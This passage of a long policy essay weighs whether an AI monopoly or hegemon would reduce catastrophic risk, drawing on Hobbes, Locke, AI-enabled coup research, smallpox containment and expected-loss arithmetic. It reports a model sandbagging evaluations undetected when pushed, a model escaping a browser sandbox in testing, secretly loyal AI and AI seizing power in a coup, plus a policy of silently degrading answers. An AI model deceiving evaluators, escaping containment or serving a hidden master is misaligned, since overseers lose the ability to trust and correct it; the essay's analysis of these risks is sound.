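Published safety research is close to a public good, because any developer can use a method without using it up. Repairs to widely used software are similar. But the hegemon could defend one country's networks and refuse to defend another's, so it could use protection to coerce other countries. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports that the US government already uses access to its companies' AI in this way, increasingly linking it to talks on trade, security and diplomacy.

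The United States is the obvious candidate for hegemon. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 it had about 75% of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, while China had 15%. Segal still calls the AI world bipolar because both countries are so far ahead of the rest. The US government has so far spent little on AI safety, as the small budget of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation shows. It looks more like the America of 1930, which was able to pay for order but not very willing, than the America of 1947.

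If Snidal is right, the United States would not have to pay alone. China and a few other countries would also gain from preventing a catastrophe, and together they could fund monitoring and research that none of them would fund alone. They would first have to agree that the danger was real.

Hegemonic stability theory does not require an AI monopoly. Britain faced large French and Russian armies at the height of its power, and the United States faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union from 1949. The American atomic monopoly, the closest case to sole possession, ended after four years. Monteiro says that his theory would no longer apply if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad. The evidence about hegemons therefore concerns a dominant power among other armed states, whose weapons limit what it can demand. A supporter of the theory could want the United States to lead in AI and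 set safety rules while expecting China to keep its own frontier systems.

### The AI hegemon debate of 2026

In August 2026, people in the industry argued publicly about whether a company could become a hegemon. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that several people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei suggest that Anthropic might end up as the world's only private company, alongside governments. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic called this "completely false" and that Baker withdrew the claim. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that former White House AI adviser David Sacks pointed out that Amodei's reply did not address the story.

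Their disagreement about policy is more useful. Baker argued that regulation concentrates power in a few companies and politicians, so it would be better to spread AI widely. Amodei called this a "false choice", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because advanced models need so much computing power. Publishing models does not solve this, since a few companies still own most of the chips. Rules that exempt smaller developers could therefore restrain the leaders and help their challengers. Amodei has a commercial interest in such rules, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

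There is some evidence of concentration in the AI industry. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a review of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, counts only five companies that could afford to develop a leading model and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?*, Noah Smith asks whether hacking will strengthen these two companies. If attackers use the best model, defenders have to buy one at least as good, so both sides pay the same few suppliers.

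However, leads in AI have been short. In 2023 Anthropic had about 150 employees, and far fewer people used its product than ChatGPT. In November 2026 it had the largest stock market launch in history, according to NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026). Such a fast rise shows that an early leader's position isn't safe, including Anthropic's. Open models also keep catching up with the leading ones, a pattern that oiip's *The Great AI Game* compares to a rubber band.

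A company would also make an odd hegemon in Kindleberger's sense. He expected a dominant state to pay for order because it received a large share of the benefit, but a company earns money only from customers it can charge. If it captured 10% of the benefit in the earlier example, it would get only 3, so it would not spend 10. It might still provide some order when that suited its business. Smith notes that Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model to look first for security flaws in critical systems. But a company that sells protection may profit when the world is dangerous, which would make it more like Tilly's racketeer.

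*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines an AI hegemon more strictly, as an entity that no rival or coalition of rivals can effectively constrain, which is close to having a decisive strategic advantage. An actor would reach that position if its power became self-sustaining before others could recognize the threat, join forces and respond. Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all expanded quickly at first, but then slowed and gave their enemies time to unite. By this argument, a fast transition to superintelligence would favor an American hegemon, while a transition over decades would let China and smaller powers form a coalition.

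One commenter on the post points out that copies of the same AI may cooperate much better than people do. Large organizations usually become harder to manage as they grow, but one run by AI copies might not, so it could keep growing where earlier empires stalled. Another commenter doubts that the hegemon would be a country, since the developer would control the system and the developer's government might not.

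For now, governments have the advantage over AI developers, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, governments might have only months to act against a developer, whereas Napoleon's enemies needed more than a decade to defeat him. Governments would also have to recognize the danger while the developer still looked like an ordinary business.

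## Locke's objection that the sovereign may be worse than anarchy

If nobody could stop a company or government that had gained an AI monopoly, everyone else's safety would depend on how it chose to behave. According to Premise 6, people would still be safer than under the rivalry the monopoly replaced. The classic objection comes from Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke was mainly answering defenders of the divine right of kings, but his criticism of absolute rulers applies directly to Hobbes's sovereign.

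### Polecats, foxes and lions

Locke grants that life without government has serious drawbacks, because people who judge their own disputes favor themselves and their friends and punish their enemies too harshly. He accepts that government is the proper remedy, but points out in section 13 that "absolute monarchs are but men". A monarch who answers to nobody also judges his own disputes, and his subjects must submit even when he is mistaken or angry. In the state of nature, someone who judges badly at least has to answer to the rest of mankind.

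In section 93 Locke concedes that absolute monarchs provide courts to settle quarrels among their subjects. He compares this to an owner who stops his animals from hurting one another because he profits from their work. The courts do nothing to protect the subjects from the monarch. Locke says that people who submit to such a ruler for safety take care to avoid polecats and foxes, but are "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

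In section 137, Locke argues that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone exposed to 100,000 men acting separately. The commander's will may be no better than anyone else's, but his force is 100,000 times stronger, and people who submit to him disarm themselves and arm him. Men acting separately want different things, and a victim can fight them or find allies.

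This comparison assumes that a single man can do only limited damage. If premise 2 is right and almost any developer could cause a catastrophe, individual developers may be as dangerous as the sovereign. Locke's objection is therefore strong where AI mainly helps people spy, hack and fight, and weaker where AI would let a small group start a pandemic.

AI companies already judge their own disputes on a small scale. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes a 2026 policy under which Anthropic's models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to set it. The complaints probably carried more weight because the researchers could switch to another company's models,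 which a monopolist's users could not do.

Locke also worried about succession. He thought early communities had often trusted one good man to rule without conditions, and then ended up with heirs who were nothing like him. If each new head of an AI monopoly had a 90% chance of being decent, the chance that the first five were all decent would be only 59%.

Locke still wanted people to have a government. He wanted it to rule by published laws that also bound the lawmakers, and he wanted different people to make and enforce those laws. If a government betrayed its trust, the people could remove it. An enforced ban whose inspectors answered to independent courts might satisfy him, but MAGIC would not, because it has no courts or powers of removal.

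### Hobbes's reply

Hobbes had already answered much of this in *Leviathan*. He thought that any government was better than civil war, and that limits on a ruler don't solve the problem because someone has to decide whether the ruler has broken them. Whoever can enforce that decision is the real sovereign, who then needs limits too. Locke stops this regress by making the people the final judges, with a right to resist by force.

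Hobbes also thought that a ruler's own interest would protect his subjects. In chapter 19 he argues that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor, or too weak to fight his enemies. In his introduction he compares the state to an artificial man whose strength is the wealth of its members, and in chapter 23 he describes the officials who act for the sovereign as its nerves, hands, eyes and ears. In chapter 24 he doubts that a sovereign could live off its own property. His example is William the Conqueror, who kept land for himself, though he and his successors still taxed their subjects' land.

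A ruler's need for his subjects has never reliably protected them. Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge all needed their subjects and killed millions of them anyway. Still, Hobbes and Locke both relied on that need. Hobbes expected it to make a ruler take some care of his people, and Locke expected it to leave them able to remove him. If AI ended that need, it would weaken Locke's argument as much as Hobbes's.

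### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Soldiers can stop a ruler by refusing to shoot, but only if enough of them refuse. In March 1917 the garrison in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, mutinied and joined the demonstrators it had been ordered to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and other commanders obeyed. Even a mass refusal would be harmless to a ruler whose armed drones and robots followed orders.

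Officials can also refuse to obey. When Wolfgang Kapp and mutinous troops seized Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants would not carry out his orders and workers went on strike. His government collapsed within a week. AI systems that could watch the population, run the tax office and draft orders might have let Kapp do without the civil servants.

Taxpayers can also restrain a ruler, though more slowly. Charles I ruled England for eleven years without a parliament, but he had to call one in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. Its members demanded limits on his power, though Hobbes could point out that civil war followed two years later. If AI and robots produced most of a country's wealth, whoever owned them could pay for a government without asking anyone for taxes.

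Oil states offer a partial test of this last point, since their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and did not find that oil made them less democratic. But even an oil state needs soldiers and clerks, so neither result shows what would happen if a ruler could do without all three groups.

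In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores that case. He argues that elites have always depended on other people's labor, and that capable AI and robots could end that dependence. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support people who had lost their jobs. Eventually they might see no reason for most people to exist. Carvalho presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

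For some time, a ruler with powerful AI would still need people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines. These workers could refuse, as soldiers and officials have done, but there would be fewer of them, so the ruler could more easily pay them well or watch them closely.

### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a few people could exploit this change. They are concerned with AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They point out that even dictators today need others to keep them in power. With such AI, the leaders of an AI project, a head of state or military officials might not need that help, even in an established democracy.

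*AI-enabled coups* describes three dangers. Leaders could replace human staff with AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could make an AI system secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve a government. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to stage a coup.

An AI monopoly would make all three dangers worse. No rival developer could expose or resist the leaders' system, or one that an insider had tampered with, and exclusive access is the purpose of a monopoly. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties, which a monopolist could adopt. But they also want developers to share frontier systems with several parties, and they want governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, which a monopoly would rule out.

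A coup might also increase the danger that the monopoly was supposed to reduce. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at LessWrong argues that plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and could not easily use other people to control it. A system with its own aims could then seize power. No one has attempted such a coup, so this is a forecast.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones:

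| Factor | Likely effect of a single project | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less racing | Regulation could also reduce it, and rivals sometimes compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled chips could extend the American lead, but bureaucracy could shorten it and China might merge its own projects |
| Concentration of power | More concentrated | Good design might limit it, and power might concentrate anyway |
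| Theft of models | Unclear | Thieves would have fewer targets but more reason to attack, perhaps earlier |

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse, mainly because of the third factor. Rival developers have to sell good products to stay in business, which spreads powerful AI to the rest of society. A single project would not face this pressure. It would also probably work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centers of power. Rules could require the project to share its models and stay out of politics, but its leaders could abandon those rules more easily than they could get rid of competitors.

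The conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. They admit that someone more worried about such a catastrophe, or about the spread of dangerous technology, could reasonably prefer a single project. They also expect the difference between a well-run and a badly run project to matter more than the number of projects.

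Some people reply that AI development will end up in one project anyway. In that case, the fair comparison would be between a monopoly with safeguards and one without. Forethought doubts that a single project is inevitable. For example, if the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of building it, two developers could split the market and both make a profit.

The study is a rough note that relies on reasoning rather than data, and it covers only Western projects. A worldwide monopoly would strengthen the case for centralizing by ending the race with China, but would weaken it by removing the main foreign power able to resist whoever held the monopoly.

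Some opponents think a single project would be wrong even if its leaders behaved well, because everyone else would live at the leaders' mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free. These opponents also doubt that the leaders would keep behaving well. Most people behave decently partly because they need others' cooperation and approval, and someone with overwhelming power would need neither. Leading the project would also attract people who wanted that power.

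### Thiel's warning about fear

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, thinks that fear of catastrophe could itself lead to tyranny. In *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, d'Ancona quotes a 2025 interview in which Thiel said that people's default answer to threats such as AI and nuclear weapons is "one-world governance", and warned that this could produce a "one-world totalitarian state". Thiel identifies its ruler with the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy, who would gain power by encouraging these fears. According to *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel also expects such a state to be stagnant and considers AI the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.

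In a 2026 essay, Thiel and Sam Wolfe describe the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about safety and global coordination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel regards AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires", who would build treaties and institutions that a later tyrant could take over.

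That last claim does not depend on theology. It is close to Locke's worry about succession, and it fits Hobbes well, since his people submit out of fear. But the danger a tyrant exploits can still be real. International institutions also don't always become tyrannies. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s and has not come close to governing anyone.

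Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies, and that calling them servants of evil makes it impossible to discuss whether a particular rule is any good. Thiel's argument is also one-sided, because a company or a national AI project could become the unchecked power Locke feared as easily as a global regulator could, and any of them would want surveillance and data tools like Palantir's.

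### Whether a tyranny could become permanent

Hobbes's followers can answer that nothing could undo human extinction, while many tyrannies have fallen. If the choice is between a risk of extinction and a risk of bad government, they would accept bad government and wait for it to end. The difficulty is that AI could block the ways in which tyrannies have usually ended:

| How a tyranny ended | Example | What a worldwide AI monopoly might change |
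|---|---|---|
| The ruler died and his successors changed course | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | AI could go on enforcing a dead ruler's orders |
| Army officers overthrew the government | Portugal, 1974 | An army of machines might have no officers to rebel |
| Crowds protested and soldiers changed sides | The Philippines, 1986 | AI could find the organizers early, and machines might never change sides |
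| A foreign army invaded | Cambodia, 1979 | No foreign army could match the monopolist's |

A tyranny would not have to be permanent for this to matter. If it had a 2% chance of ending each year, it would last 50 years on average and have a 13% chance of surviving for a century. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.01%, the tyranny would last 10,000 years on average and would almost certainly survive the first century.

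Nobody knows whether AI could make a government that secure. The rulers might quarrel, make a disastrous mistake or decide to give up power. Their AI might also stop obeying them, but that could cause the extinction people had submitted to the government to avoid.

The Hobbesian answer is also hard to reconcile with premise 5, which requires the monopolist to find and stop every secret AI project in the world. A monopolist that could do this could probably also find and stop every conspiracy against it, so one weak enough to overthrow might be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

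Even a very long tyranny might be better than extinction, since people would still be alive and some might live well. But a ruler who no longer needed people might let them die, or kill them. Carvalho suggests that rule by an AI elite might not be much better than AI destroying humanity.

### Several powers, several tyrannies

The other Hobbesian answer, which is harder to dismiss, is that dividing AI among several powers may not prevent tyranny. If AI frees rulers from depending on their people, it could do so in every country that has it. The United States, China and others might each become a tyranny while still threatening one another with war. George Orwell imagined something like this in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three totalitarian states use an endless war to justify their control. Locke compared absolute monarchy with a state of nature in which people could still defend themselves.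 But people living under several AI powers might be no more able to defend themselves than people living under one.

If control were divided among several powers, people living under a tyranny could still flee abroad, or another state could overthrow their government. If five powers each had an independent 30% chance of becoming a tyranny, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did, but only a 0.2% chance that all five did. With a single holder, there would be the same 30% chance of tyranny, but it would cover the whole world.

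If several countries tried to keep powerful AI under the law, one could succeed where others failed, whereas a worldwide monopoly might get only one attempt. This holds even though the countries' risks would not really be independent. A government that feared an AI-run rival might copy its methods, and a free country might lose a war to a tyranny that spent nothing on its people.

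## Monopolies limited to the most dangerous capabilities

Locke's objection is weaker if the single holder controls less. In a narrow-mandate monopoly, one holder has the sole right to a listed set of the most dangerous AI activities or capabilities, and everyone else is free to do the rest. Similarly, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed in 1946 to leave power plants to individual countries. People could still buy AI from competing companies, and governments could still run systems of their own, which makes premise 6 easier to defend. Premise 4 may be easier to defend too, because excluded governments would lose less. But someone has to decide what goes on the list and keep it short.

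### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest threshold is an amount of training compute, because officials can apply it before a system exists. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26. These laws give developers extra duties rather than reserving any systems for a single holder, but a monopoly could use the same kind of threshold.

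In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on total computation and its speed. Developers would report any model that used more than 10^25 FLOP or ran faster than 10^18 FLOP per second. Nobody could exceed 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 FLOP per second. As of March 2025, nobody had used 10^27 FLOP to train a model. A cluster running at the speed limit would reach the limit on total computation in about 116 days.

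Aguirre proposes an enforced ban on AI systems above the caps and a market below them regulated through licences and lawsuits. Developers would be liable for harm, even without fault, if their system combined high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers of a system that lacked one of these, such as a self-driving car, would face ordinary liability. Aguirre also endorses a plan to put all frontier development under one international body, but thinks it would take even more political will.

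Compute is a poor guide to some dangers. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. A tool for designing pathogens might use just as little, so Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly regardless of how much computation it used.

The second kind of line would reserve dangerous capabilities identified by testing, such as advanced cyberattack or pathogen design. This is closer to what people fear, but a system has to exist before anyone can test it. MAGIC's designers worried that a system could become dangerous during training, and Aguirre thinks that a developer that has paid for a powerful system will be under enormous pressure to use it. A system might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September, could deliberately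 do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this result does not show that Astra would evade them unprompted.

A third way to draw the line is by stage of development. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, has suggested a single project that would pre-train models and assess them for catastrophic risks. The project could do only the post-training this work required, including building AI agents for research. More than five companies would adapt its models and sell them.

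The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying, and Western developers would no longer race one another to pre-train larger models. Davidson says more work is needed to see whether rules could limit the project's power. Its staff would still have the strongest models before anyone else, along with agents able to improve them. *AI-enabled coups* warns about this kind of exclusive access.

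Post-training can also add dangerous abilities. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI held back a large run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, usually after pre-training. Under a monopoly on pre-training, companies could still do such runs unless the rules covered them too.

| Line | What only the holder may do | When officials can apply it | Main weakness |
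|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train models above a set size | Before training | Misses small but dangerous systems |
| Tested capability | Run systems that pass a test of dangerous skills | After at least some training | Tests can miss abilities |
| Stage of development | Pre-train the largest models | During development | Later training can add dangerous abilities |

### Smallpox virus in two laboratories

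One restriction of this kind, the agreement to keep the smallpox virus at only two sites, has lasted for about forty years. Smallpox killed at least 400 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Time's *Smallpox Virus Found in Unsecured Government Lab* traces the agreement to the death of Janet Parker, a British medical photographer who was exposed through a laboratory accident in 1978 and was the last person to die of the disease.

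*Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022) reports that 75 laboratories held the smallpox virus in 1975. By 1984 only two did, one in Moscow and the other at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. In 1994 Russian ministries moved the Moscow stock to VECTOR, an institute in Siberia where both authors work. The World Health Organization inspected the new laboratory the following year and made it an official repository in 1997.

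WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the rules. Scientists need WHO's permission for any research on the live virus and must do it at one of the two sites. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome, and nobody may try to make live virus from DNA. WHO can only recommend these rules, so each country has to put them into its own law.

WHO is supposed to send outside experts to each site every two years. In May 2017, a team spent five days at the CDC, including one day inspecting the high-containment facility. Two of the inspectors entered the vault where the CDC stores variola virus, and two representatives from VECTOR observed the visit. The team found nothing that needed immediate correction. But the laboratory had closed for maintenance, so the inspectors did not see anyone work with the virus, and WHO (2018) stressed that the CDC remained responsible for safety.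 Some visits have also been late. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, probably in part because of the pandemic.

Inspectors visit only the places they know about. In 2014, government workers cleaning out a storage room in Maryland found 16 old vials, six of which contained live smallpox virus. Nobody had hidden them, but according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*, no single person had been responsible for the room.

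Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. The Soviet defector Ken Alibek said that his country's weapons program had made tons of smallpox virus, though the Soviet Union held one of the two authorized stocks. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* also cites an American intelligence review's conclusion that four countries, including Iraq and North Korea, had undeclared stocks. Such conclusions can be wrong, and investigators found no smallpox virus in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

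Technology has also weakened the restriction. In 2016 Canadian researchers made live horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov argue that destroying the official smallpox stocks would now be pointless, because someone could make the virus from scratch. They work at VECTOR and so have an interest in keeping the stocks, but the horsepox experiment also worried WHO's advisers.

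Even so, smallpox has not returned, and two rival governments have let foreign experts inspect the laboratories, though no common power could compel them to. A similar restriction on AI would be much harder because many businesses want the most capable AI, whereas hardly anyone outside research wants smallpox virus. An estimated 600–700 million doses of vaccine are also in storage to defend against smallpox. And the smallpox restriction allowed two holders, so neither government had to trust the other with the only stock.

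### Company limits on cyber capabilities

In 2026, AI companies themselves began restricting dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when told only the goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first model to qualify. In one test, Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

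OpenAI still released Astra widely on September 3. It restricted only the advanced cyber work, first to a small group of testers and then to members of its Daybreak program. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find and exploit flaws. Partners include IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare.

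The line therefore separates permitted from forbidden uses of a single model, and OpenAI enforces it by training Astra to refuse and by monitoring what it does. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. About one in twelve requests still got past the refusals, though other safeguards might have stopped them.

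Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos 5 to selected users and released Fable 5 to the public. Lutnick's June order overrode that choice, but no law had specified which models either company had to restrict.

OpenAI defined Critical, judged whether Astra met the definition and chose who would get access. It also has a financial interest in these decisions, since Fortune (2026) reports that it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a crucial source of revenue. The company may well have chosen sensibly, but a hospital it turned away would have no independent body to appeal to. Such limits also bind only the company that sets them, so they stop containing the capability once a competitor releases an equally capable model without them.

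### Why a threshold has to fall

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years (10^26 / 3^5). A 100-day training run would then need about 120 H100 chips instead of 29,000.

At 2025 prices, the cost of those chips would fall from about $900 million to less than $4 million. Pilz and colleagues also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years. At that rate, the cost would fall further, to about $700,000. A few large companies and governments can afford $900 million, but thousands of universities and small firms could afford $700,000.

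The rate is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate for image recognition in which the computation needed halved every nine months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, that range makes an enormous difference:

| Time for the requirement to halve | Fall per year | Requirement after five years | Chips for a 100-day run |
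|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 1,500 |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 1 × 10^24 | 280 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 6 × 10^23 | 160 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2 × 10^22 | 7 |

These estimates use data from 2023 or earlier, so the current rate may differ. In 2025 Gundlach and colleagues argued that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones. If so, a low threshold might not have to fall as quickly.

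A fixed compute threshold will eventually miss dangerous systems, but repeatedly lowering it will catch more and more harmless ones. A threshold based on capabilities avoids this problem, but the authority would still have to test systems from many more developers. Aguirre accepts that compute caps will become harder to maintain and may stop being useful, and mainly wants them to buy time.

### Whether the power can stay narrow

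Hobbes would say that a holder whose monopoly covered only the most dangerous capabilities could not keep the peace. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he argues that a sovereign's main powers are inseparable. If a ruler gives away command of the army, he cannot enforce the judgments of his courts. If he gives away the power to raise money, he cannot pay the army. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers. He did allow a sovereign to transfer lesser rights, such as coining money, as long as the sovereign could still protect its subjects.

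A modern version of his argument is that enforcing a narrow ban may require broad surveillance. If 120 chips were enough for a forbidden training run, an authority would have to watch every cluster of at least that size, and a ban on pathogen design might require it to watch biology laboratories too.

Aguirre replies that so few companies make AI chips that their cooperation would be enough. Without having to reveal anyone's data, the chips could report their location, refuse to connect to unapproved chips, or stop working unless someone renewed their licence. This is a good answer as long as dangerous systems need thousands of specialized chips, but Aguirre admits that the rules would gradually extend to smaller clusters and perhaps to single chips. Whoever renewed the licences could also switch off much of a country's computing. Aguirre suggests that several parties might have to approve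 each renewal, whereas Hobbes would probably have wanted a single party to hold that power.

General-purpose models raise a different difficulty because skill at finding security flaws helps people both attack systems and repair them. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Defenders have already faced such limits. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July attack.

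Federal states are the obvious counterexample to Hobbes. In the United States, the federal government controls the currency and the army, while the states run most policing and schools. This division has lasted more than two centuries, though Hobbes could cite the Civil War as evidence against it. Specialized agencies have even narrower powers. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft without running an airline, and medicines regulators control who may supply drugs that can both heal and kill. Daybreak's tiers work similarly, except that a company decides who qualifies.

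These examples only partly answer Hobbes. A federation has a supreme court to settle the limits of each government's powers, and an agency has a state to enforce its orders. An international AI authority would have neither unless its members created them, so it might have to rely on governments' cooperation, as WHO does with smallpox.

Narrow powers can also grow. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. The powers of an authority in charge of "dangerous capabilities" could expand in the same way, since almost any skill in a general-purpose model might contribute to an attack.

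## Conditions under which the trade would be acceptable

Even a narrow monopoly could provoke a war or grow into a tyranny, so its supporters have to show that it would prevent more harm than it risks causing. They need to compare the danger from rival developers (premise 2) with the dangers from a bid for monopoly (premise 4) and from whoever wins it (premise 6).

### Comparing the expected losses

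An expected loss is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. In this example, an AI catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a tyranny as a loss of t, so t is 0.5 if tyranny is half as bad. The other numbers are only illustrations.

1. Ten rival developers carry an 18% risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier example, for an expected loss of 0.18.
2. A monopoly still carries a 2% risk, for an expected loss of 0.02.
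3. The bid for monopoly has a 3% chance of starting a war half as bad as the catastrophe, which adds 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015.
4. The holder has a 20% chance of becoming a tyrant, which adds 0.2t.
5. The monopoly is worth having if 0.02 + 0.015 + 0.2t is less than 0.18, so t must be below 0.145/0.2, or about 0.73.

Someone who accepts these numbers and thinks tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe should favor the monopoly. Someone who thinks it would be equally bad should oppose it. The limit of 0.73 moves if one number is half or twice as large:

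| Number | Limit on t if the number is half as large | Limit on t if it is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe with rivals (18%) | 0.28 | 1.63 |
| Chance of tyranny (20%) | 1.45 | 0.36 |
| Risk of catastrophe under the monopoly (2%) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Chance of war (3%) | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The risk from rivals and the chance of tyranny matter most. War matters little here only because the bid has just a 3% chance of starting it. If that chance were 32%, the monopoly would not be worth having even if tyranny did no harm.

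The calculation also assumes that the bid succeeds. If the bid had a one-in-ten chance of success and failure left the race unchanged, the limit would fall to 0.05, because the bidder would take the full risk of war for a tenth of the expected benefit.

A supporter could object that the 18% risk covers only one year. Over ten years it would grow to 87%, and the monopoly would be worth having even if tyranny were three times as bad as the catastrophe. But the chance of tyranny would probably grow too. At 20% a year, it would reach 89% after ten years, and the limit would return to about 0.75.

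A bigger problem is that the example compares a monopoly with doing nothing. In the earlier case, where a regulator stopped only the careless developer, the remaining risk was about 4%. If the alternative to a monopoly is that regulator, the limit falls to 0.025, so tyranny would have to be almost harmless for the trade to be acceptable.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the available estimates are hard to use. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave competition among developers a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and concentration of power an 18% chance. With practical, affordable precautions,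 their estimates fell to 7% and 11%. Modest measures would therefore reduce the danger from competition, which a monopoly is supposed to remove, more than the danger from concentrated power, which a monopoly would probably increase.

These figures are imperfect inputs to the calculation, though. The survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and "power centralization" included unequal sharing of AI's benefits as well as tyranny. It also put permanent authoritarian rule in the same category as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such rule might belong closer to 100 million.

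Estimates of the probability of tyranny are even rougher. In a post for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. Like Thiel, he warned that efforts to prevent catastrophes could produce such a government. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at "far less than 50%" even if a world government already existed. Neither was estimating what an AI monopolist would do. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that a permanent dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. That would make t at least 1, which is too high for the monopoly in the main example to be acceptable.

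A single figure for catastrophe also combines different dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes several, including the misuse of AI that obeys its owner and a gradual transfer of power to AI as competition makes people rely on it. A monopoly might slow that transfer by reducing competition, but it would not stop the holder from misusing its own system. A risk of 2% also might not stay at 2%, because a danger that people have avoided for years can return when the technology or the people in charge change.

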